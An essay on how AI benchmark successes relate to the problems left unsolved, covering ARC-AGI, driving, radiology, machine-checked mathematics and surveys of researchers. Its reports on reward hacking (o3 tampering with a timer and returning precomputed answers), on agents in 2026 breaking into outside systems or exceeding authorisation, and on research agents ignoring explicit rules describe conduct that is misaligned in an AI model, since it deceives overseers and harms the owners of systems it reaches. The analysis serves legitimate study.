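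That success is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Leading language models are thousands of times larger. If such a small model can solve a third of the puzzles, a moderate score doesn't require anything like general intelligence, though a score of 91% may still require much more.

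By then the ARC Prize foundation had moved on to a third version. Grid puzzles give the solver all the necessary information at the start, so the foundation designed the new version to test whether a solver can explore an unfamiliar environment, build a model of it, set goals, and plan. It also began to score efficiency. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

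ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. But less than six months later, Astra with the Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is fairly demanding because it excludes everyone who gave up. Kamradt and his colleagues had noticed that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works.

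ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it still held that view in September. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Under ARC Prize's approach, no single version can settle whether AGI exists. It would be stronger evidence if the organization's staff could no longer invent tasks that people learn easily and AI doesn't.

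### Tests that were still hard in December 2026

The leading models have not saturated ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions. The best score is 81.2%, and the winner of the separate contest for open-source systems scored 72.56%, so nobody has yet claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

The score of 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam also leaves room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because some of the questions AI still gets wrong are probably faulty. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index of AI ability with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

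Models taking the exam also state how confident they are in each answer, which exposes a weakness that the accuracy score doesn't show. In May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy in Scale AI's table, at 46%. Its calibration error was 51%, meaning that its stated confidence was typically about 50 points away from its actual success rate.

Reliability is a problem in office work too. AA-AnalystAgent tests whether a model can use real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

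The average success rate on a single attempt must be at least 62.5%. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the average would be about 91%, because the chance of succeeding on all five attempts would then be 0.91⁵, or roughly 62.5%. If the model always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the rest, the average would be 62.5%. An employer would need to know which case applies, since a model that fails on the same questions every time is easier to plan around than one that fails unpredictably.

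Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October to make it harder. It dropped three tests, added two, and put 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers. One of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, grades code by whether a project's maintainers would accept it, which is closer to real work than passing a fixed set of checks. On October 27, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on the new index. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

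## What a success shows about the problems that remain

When AI saturates a benchmark, forecasters still have to judge how much of the larger problem is left. A car that crosses a desert by itself may or may not be close to driving through a city, and a model that wins mathematics contests may or may not be close to proving new theorems. Nobody has measured what is left at that point, so people estimate it from the success. Critics have attacked this inference since the 1960s.

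### The first-step fallacy and the Lighthill report

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the mistake the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, explains that calling an early success a "first step" assumes that a successful last step exists. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, repeats a joke by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, that such claims were like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

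This reasoning is valid, but it only removes a reason for optimism and gives no reason to think the remaining problems are out of reach. Dreyfus went further and argued that AI based on hand-written rules was bound to fail, mainly because of common sense. Events have mostly supported him. The rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s failed on unfamiliar cases because, as Mitchell explains, the human experts relied on knowledge they weren't aware of and so couldn't write down.

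Systems that learn from data have a different record. Each generation of language models did more than the last, and forecasters who expected the improvement to stop were usually wrong. Anyone who cited the first-step fallacy after 2020 to predict a stall would have done badly.

In 1973 the British research council received a similar warning from James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey of AI and replies from other scientists, including Donald Michie. Lighthill's main objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search as a problem gets larger. If a game offers 30 moves each turn, there are 900 sequences of two moves and about 590 trillion sequences of ten. A method that works on a small problem can therefore be useless on a realistic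 one.

Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and an attempt to connect the two by building robots and general programs. According to a summary of the *Lighthill report*, he expected automation to become ordinary engineering within 25 years and brain modeling to merge with psychology and neurobiology, while researchers would abandon the attempt to connect them. He also noted that chess programs played no better than human amateurs. McCarthy observed in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field.

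Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, one year before Lighthill's 25 years ended. It used special hardware and a lot of hand-tuned chess knowledge, which fits his view that general search doesn't scale. AlphaGo then learned much of its knowledge of Go from its own games, a solution his survey didn't anticipate. Researchers also never abandoned general programs. Lighthill had identified a real obstacle, but he was wrong to assume that it would last. Mitchell reports that his survey and a similar American one had already led to sharp cuts in funding.

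### Which tasks turn out to be hard

The inference also goes wrong because people judge difficulty by their own effort. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could do well on intelligence tests and at checkers, but that it was hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that human senses and movement evolved over about a billion years, so people use them without noticing how much work they involve, whereas deliberate reasoning evolved recently and feels difficult.

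The 2016 AI Impacts survey is a good test of Moravec's paradox. Researchers expected machines to master folding laundry 28 years before mastering the Putnam mathematics contest. Machines had not mastered laundry by the predicted date, but they succeeded at the Putnam about 25 years early.

Moravec's paradox has held up less well for perception than for movement. Machines now recognise speech and ordinary photographs well, though altered images could easily fool them for a long time. Movement is still difficult, which may have less to do with evolution than with training data. The internet contains an enormous amount of text but very few recordings of what a robot's motors should do.

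Mitchell lists four common errors, including the first-step fallacy and the misjudgement of difficulty. A third is what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", naming a program or test after the human ability it is supposed to have or measure. When models beat people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, news outlets reported that computers read better than humans, although the models could get many answers from statistical shortcuts. The fourth is assuming that intelligence can exist apart from a body.

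Some of her examples have held up better than others. In 2021 she listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as much harder to build than people had expected. ChatGPT appeared the next year and made fluent conversation common, but household robots are still rare. If intelligence needs a body, it is also hard to explain why systems without one have made so much progress in mathematics and programming.

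People can also make the opposite mistake and discount a success. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. Douglas Hofstadter recorded a similar remark in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. This tendency is called the AI effect, and it makes the remaining problem look as large as ever no matter what machines achieve.

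Sometimes the change of mind is justified. In the same book Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that he had been wrong about what chess requires. Someone who concluded in 1997 that chess was a poor test of intelligence had learned this from the result, and wasn't just raising the standard because a machine had met it.

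### Driving and the cost of rare situations

In 2004 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

Such rapid progress made ordinary driving look close. Mitchell collected some of the predictions that followed. In 2016, *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million within a year. None of these predictions came true.

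The desert course had no pedestrians, cyclists or ordinary traffic, and it was far too short to reveal rare failures. In RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *r* is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. At the human rate, that is 275 million miles, or roughly two million runs of the desert course. It would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

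A single unusual event can also do a company serious harm. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in 2024.

Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. The desert race was therefore an early sign of driverless taxis, but they took another fifteen years to arrive. The services still operate only in chosen areas, and staff can advise a car remotely when its software can't handle a situation, so their success doesn't show that a car can drive anywhere a person can.

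### Radiology and the rest of the job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A year later a Stanford group reported that its model, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists.

Results like this didn't always carry over to other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a similar model on X-rays from two sources. It ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time on new images from the same sources, but 82% of the time on images from a third source. The model had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

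Radiologists have not disappeared. Deena Mousa reported in *The algorithm will see you now* (2025) that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. She cited a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Even if software did all of that, a radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as much work (1/0.64). Hospitals might then need fewer radiologists, or doctors might order more scans. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

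### Mathematics, from contests to open problems

In mathematics, by contrast, AI solved the remaining problems much sooner than most people expected. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new insight. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054.

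At the start of 2026 the evidence still fitted those expectations. A group of mathematicians tested AI on ten research problems they had solved but not yet published. Scientific American called the results lukewarm, in line with the two or three correct solutions that the mathematician Daniel Litt had expected from public models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that in a second round, AI received at least one passing grade from expert referees on seven of the ten problems.

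In May OpenAI announced that AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August it published results on ten more problems. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time.

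#### What people have checked

Most of the recent claims rely on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. If the code passes, it proves the statement written in it. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the original problem and that nothing has interfered with the check.

This table gives the state of the main claims in late November 2026:

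| Claim | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, by OpenAI | September 8 | The Lean code passes, but doesn't match the written proof |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | October 6 | Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, by OpenAI | October 26 | A committee of five physicists accepted it on November 10 |
| A stronger Navier–Stokes result, by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | November 20 | Nobody outside the team had checked it by November 22 |
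| Riemann hypothesis, by Alpöge with Claude | November 20 | Several independent programs accept the Lean proof |

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement, which comes from Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

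Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It also passed every check (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. The Clay prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (unwire.hk, 2026, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*).

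A Lean check does not show that a written proof published alongside the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a short example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot used the correct factors in its Lean proof, so the proof passed even though the written argument was wrong.

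They found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and uses a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

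#### What the proofs leave open

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says that extracting any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper has been very difficult. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out. Rubinstein is writing an explanation for human readers, but his 265-page draft still depends on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove.

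The Yang–Mills problem is a more direct example of a success that leaves the harder part unsolved. To solve it, mathematicians must prove that the theory behind much of particle physics is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI's proof covers only the first part and builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that there is no such groundwork for the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

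He may be right, but similar guesses have a poor record. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

#### The same problems at a fixed price

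Announced successes don't show how often AI fails. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five models the same 68 open conjectures, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

This is consistent with the year's famous results, because the budgets were completely different. NPR reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes and estimates the cost at $6–10 million, at least 20,000 times the limit for one Erdős conjecture. OpenAI was also trying the other open Millennium problems at the time, and Navier–Stokes was the only one it announced as solved in September. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work.

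The choice of problems also lowers the score. Bloom picked the most interesting and apparently difficult conjectures from 652 that were still open in August, after AI had already solved others. Suppose a list has 80 easy problems, which a model solves 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which it solves 5% of the time. On the first attempt it solves about 73 of the 100. Hard problems make up 19 of the 27 left, so a second attempt would solve only about 8, or 30%, even if the model's chance of solving each problem stayed the same. The rate falls because the first attempt removed most of the easy problems.

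The 3% may also understate the model's mathematical ability, because a model can find a good argument and then fail to write it in Lean. It is still the best available evidence of how often a current model can solve an important open problem cheaply and on its own.

### When the task is only part of the work

Most research can't be checked by computer the way a mathematical proof can. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

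The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In response to automated criticism of the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

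Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The group's median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. The collaborators had underestimated the agents' engineering but were broadly right about their research.

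Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. But companies have released stronger models since then, and these results don't show the limit of what those models can do.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared how much code people write with how much software they release. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Coding activity is also an imperfect measure, since AI can make code longer without making it more useful.

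### Problems that only capable agents reveal

Some problems stay hidden until AI is good enough to run into them. A model that stops after ten minutes has little opportunity to misuse a password or get into another company's network. In 2026, agents from leading AI companies broke into outside systems or otherwise went beyond what they were authorised to do, mostly during tests and training.

Longer tasks make such failures more visible even if the agent is no less reliable per action. Suppose each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping the agent's instructions. The agent will overstep at least once in 2% of tasks that take 20 actions, but in 86% of tasks that take 2,000, because the longer task gives it a hundred times as many chances to fail. To keep the risk at 2%, developers would have to make each action about a hundred times more reliable.

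Greater skill also makes an agent more likely to succeed when it tries to get around a restriction. Weak agents usually fail, and their operators may never notice the attempt. Even the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored explicit rules about page limits and how long to spend on exploration. That did no harm in a research paper, but ignoring rules in a bank's computer system could do a lot. Forecasts of benchmark scores don't cover this kind of problem, so they can be right about capability and still give a poor idea of when companies will trust an agent to work alone.

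### When one success predicts the next

AI is most likely to keep succeeding where the remaining tasks resemble the solved ones and a computer can check the answers. Developers can then let a model make thousands of attempts and keep only the ones that pass, so more computing produces more solutions. AI went from solving all the Putnam problems to solving a Millennium problem in nine months. Even in mathematics, the next problem may need an idea for which no groundwork exists. Witten suspects this is true of the mass gap problem.

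The problems that remain after a success are likely to be harder where rare failures decide whether a system is usable, as in driving, or where the demonstration covered only one part of a job, as in radiology. It helps to ask beforehand what the failures have in common. The existing trend is a reasonable guide if the system fails only on longer versions of tasks AI can already do, but rising benchmark scores are much weaker evidence about failures that depend on judgement nobody knows how to score.

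Forecasters can also be wrong about which of these cases they are in. Before 2026, they could reasonably treat new mathematical insight as a separate ability from solving contest problems, but that distinction turned out to be a poor guide to what AI would do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis now raises the same question that chess once did, which is how far the skill behind the success extends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called the hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. *Understanding AI* suggests that the skill might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so AI could settle the hardest conjectures and still struggle with tasks like planning a wedding.

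The Erdős conjectures are a simpler test. If later models solve many more of them without human help, for the same $300 each, the successes of 2026 will have been a good guide to the rest of mathematics. They will have been a much weaker guide if the share solved stays near 3% while companies keep announcing expensive proofs of selected problems.

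## Lists of open problems and expert opinion on what is missing

AI researchers write lists of problems they think nobody has solved, or answer polls about them, and what ends up on a list depends a lot on who writes it. Mathematicians can count their open conjectures because each one stays open until somebody proves or refutes it, but AI researchers have no comparable register of open problems.

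### How researchers draw up a list

The quickest way to find out what is still unsolved is for a few people to write down what worries them. In 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, who later ran the contest on MATH and MMLU. The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it (side effects), or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It has to learn what its owner would object to without constantly asking (scalable oversight). It shouldn't experiment by putting a wet mop into a socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

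A list of open problems contains only the problems that a few people thought of. The 2016 list leaves out chatbots that make up facts, because no language model at the time wrote well enough for anyone to rely on it. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, later called factuality and trustworthiness the largest topic in AI research.

An item can also drop off a list without anyone solving it. Steinhardt and John Schulman, another of the six, helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, and safe exploration was not among its four main headings. Researchers had probably turned their attention to language models, which learned mostly from text and so had little chance to cause damage while learning.

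Reviews with many authors miss fewer open problems. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) had about forty authors, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), on how to work out what a neural network is computing, had about thirty. But long lists are hard to shorten, because the person who knows a problem best usually works on it and has little reason to declare it solved.

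| List | Authors | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | 6 | Five kinds of accident |
| *Unsolved Problems* (2021) | 4 | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the systems around a model |
| *Foundational Challenges* (2024) | About 40 | 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions |
| *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) | About 30 | Methods, uses and social questions within one research field |
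| AAAI's panel report (2025) | 24 panellists and other contributors | 17 topics, from reasoning to geopolitics |

At a workshop, the organisers decide whom to invite and often what to discuss. *A 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (2020), a set of slides published by the privacy group EPIC, gives the timetable for a 2019 roadmap. The organisers first held three small, invitation-only workshops on integrated intelligence, meaningful interaction, and learning and robotics. They held an open meeting and asked for comments on a draft only after these three themes were in place. Authors can also set aside what they hear. A task force held roundtables with AI researchers for CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), but the report attributes its ideas to its authors and not to the people they consulted.

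AAAI asked its members about six ways to make AI more factual, all chosen by the pollsters, and all six had support. Research on new neural network designs was the most popular, with 73% rating it important or very important. People rarely call research unimportant, so this kind of question does little to separate promising ideas from the rest.

### Two problems from the 2016 list

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't want. In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players.

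Much more capable models do the same. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks. In one run, o3 was asked to make a program faster. It found the correct answer that the grading code had already computed, returned it, and tampered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time.

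o3 cheated even though it could state what the user wanted, so a better description of the goal would not have been enough to prevent this. Most of the problems Amodei and his co-authors described were instead flaws in how designers specify or measure a goal. Developers can close each loophole they find, but nobody has a general solution.

There has been more progress on *scalable oversight*. In 2016 researchers worried that it would be impractical for people to judge every action an AI took. A year later Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to give. The robot learned from a second model that predicted what the person would prefer. OpenAI later used the same idea to train ChatGPT.

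Employing thousands of human raters is still expensive, and the AAAI panel describes the cost as a major bottleneck. Companies have therefore let AI do some of the rating, following principles written in plain English. The panel says that five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea that such principles could guide a leading system. The panel also calls today's methods extremely brittle.

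The remaining difficulty is how to judge work that no person can follow. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read, but there is no such checker for a business plan or a research design.

Safe exploration lost its heading in the 2021 list of open problems, but it has become urgent again because AI systems can now do damage. Companies now train agents by letting them act in real software, and in 2026 some of those agents got into outside systems during training and tests.

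### What AAAI's respondents thought

AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, chose the panel's 24 members, who worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025. They also surveyed AAAI's wider community and got 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. A fifth of all respondents were students, and more than half were in North America.

The most quoted result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, as Landymore reported in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. His headline also called the investment a dead end, which goes further than the respondents did, since someone can doubt that scaling is enough and still think it necessary. The survey's wording also makes it unclear what counts as a current approach. By March 2025 companies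 were already adding reinforcement learning, search engines and long chains of reasoning to their models. If that mixture led to AGI, both those who expected current approaches to work and those who doubted it could claim to have been right.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% also preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. That is a view about priorities, so it can't be right or wrong in the way a forecast can.

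Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. People who care about a topic are more likely to choose it, which may explain why three-quarters of those who chose embodied AI thought embodiment was important for the future of AI research.

About 62% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit logical rules. This is hard to check, because even when a system works, it can be unclear how much of it is symbolic. In the mathematics of 2026, for example, a language model found most of the arguments, and Lean, a purely symbolic program, verified them.

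The views on factuality are easier to compare with events. Around 60% of respondents disagreed that AI would soon be factual or trustworthy. To show the difficulty, the report cited results from December 2024, when the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 answered about 62% in February 2025, a month before the report came out, and in March OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search had reached 90%. A larger model and the addition of web search had made the example out of date almost at once. The respondents' broader judgement has held up longer. GPT-4.5 still gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions, and in May 2026 a leading Google model was badly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam.

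The survey also asked whether the current perception of AI's capabilities matched the reality of research and development. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports that 79% said it did not (47% disagreed and 32% strongly disagreed). Only 36% of respondents, about 171 people, answered these questions, and the chapter warns that they were self-selected.

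Respondents were not asked whether people overrate or underrate AI. The chapter takes their answers to mean that people overrate it, and a related answer supports this, since 74% said hype was driving the direction of research. But respondents could have overrated AI in some ways and underrated it in others, as forecasters did with household robots and mathematics.

### Interviews and a poll of 103 researchers

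Interviews show the reasons behind an opinion, which a percentage can't. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics.

Seventeen described much the same path: AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole research cycle. Some of them thought little was missing beyond better programming. One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth.

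Events since then support part of this picture. Four interviewees expected AI to progress from tasks of one or two hours to projects of more than forty hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on METR's measure the following February. However, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at designing research, so research judgement doesn't automatically come with coding skill.

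Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole because of how Field and colleagues found participants. They found seven by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and people who write about an idea usually take it seriously, even when they criticise it. They found another ten through recommendations and contacts, some from a training programme in AI safety. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves, but the results section puts the figure at half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

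The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent but no more representative. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the poll's 103 respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they were enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité* reports that 69.6% expected superintelligence to require a breakthrough.

Respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. Playtech gives no response rate. Even if Cybernews had drawn the respondents at random, a sample of 103 has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the true share could be between 43% and 62%. The answers are also not fully consistent, since about 23 people said AGI already exists but only 20 said current methods are enough to build it.

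Researchers may have lost much of their doubt in 18 months, but comparing 52.4% with AAAI's 76% doesn't show that. The two polls had different questions and respondents, and AAAI asked only about scaling.

### What named researchers say is missing

**Yann LeCun**, who led AI research at Meta for many years, says AI lacks a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He thought no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" that learned only from text would never know it. Within little more than a year, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could answer such questions. LeCun was wrong about this example, although answering correctly doesn't show that a model could move a table safely.

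He has also argued that errors build up as a language model writes. If each step has a probability *e* of going irreparably wrong, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a thousand steps all succeed 0.004% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but LeCun's argument assumes that nothing can undo a mistake. If a perfect checker catches each error and the model gets one more independent attempt at that step, the error rate falls to 0.01% and all thousand steps succeed about 90% of the time. Models now often correct their own mistakes, and in programming and formal proofs, software can detect their failures. The argument is still strong for tasks where nobody can check the steps.

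In early 2025 LeCun said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). By 2026 he was defining intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. By that definition, AI's rapid gains on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against his view, unless companies trained their models on many similar games, the kind of contamination Chollet and colleagues warned about.

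**Gary Marcus**, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need explicit symbols and rules to reason reliably. In 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks by then. The tasks were to understand a film, understand a novel, cook in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

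Of Marcus's tasks, AI has come closest on the proofs, where it must translate a written argument into a computer version. But Bastounis and colleagues showed that the computer version doesn't always follow the written argument. Household robots are still rare, so a robot that can cook in any kitchen looks distant. Whether AI has done the film, novel and programming tasks depends on how strictly one reads words like "reliably" and "bug-free". Marcus has also cited the success of models that use code and other symbolic tools as support for his view. That is fair, but it makes his view harder to test, because the companies added those tools while keeping neural networks.

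**Andrej Karpathy**, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that agents would need about a decade of work. He said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well, and couldn't remember what you told them. AI matched people on the OSWorld benchmark of computer tasks by the end of that year, although the set of tasks had largely changed. Karpathy based his view of reliability on his years at Tesla, where going from 90% to 99% took about as much work as adding each further nine. Agents are still unreliable in late 2026, as their uneven results on office work show.

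In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, who served on the AAAI panel, listed the breakthroughs he thought necessary. AI would have to understand language with common sense, build new concepts on old ones, discover useful high-level actions, and manage its own thinking. AI has since progressed much further on language than the list suggested. Agents that finish twelve-hour programming tasks must plan above the level of single keystrokes, though this doesn't show that they can discover new kinds of action as people do. Building up knowledge over years is still an unsolved problem.

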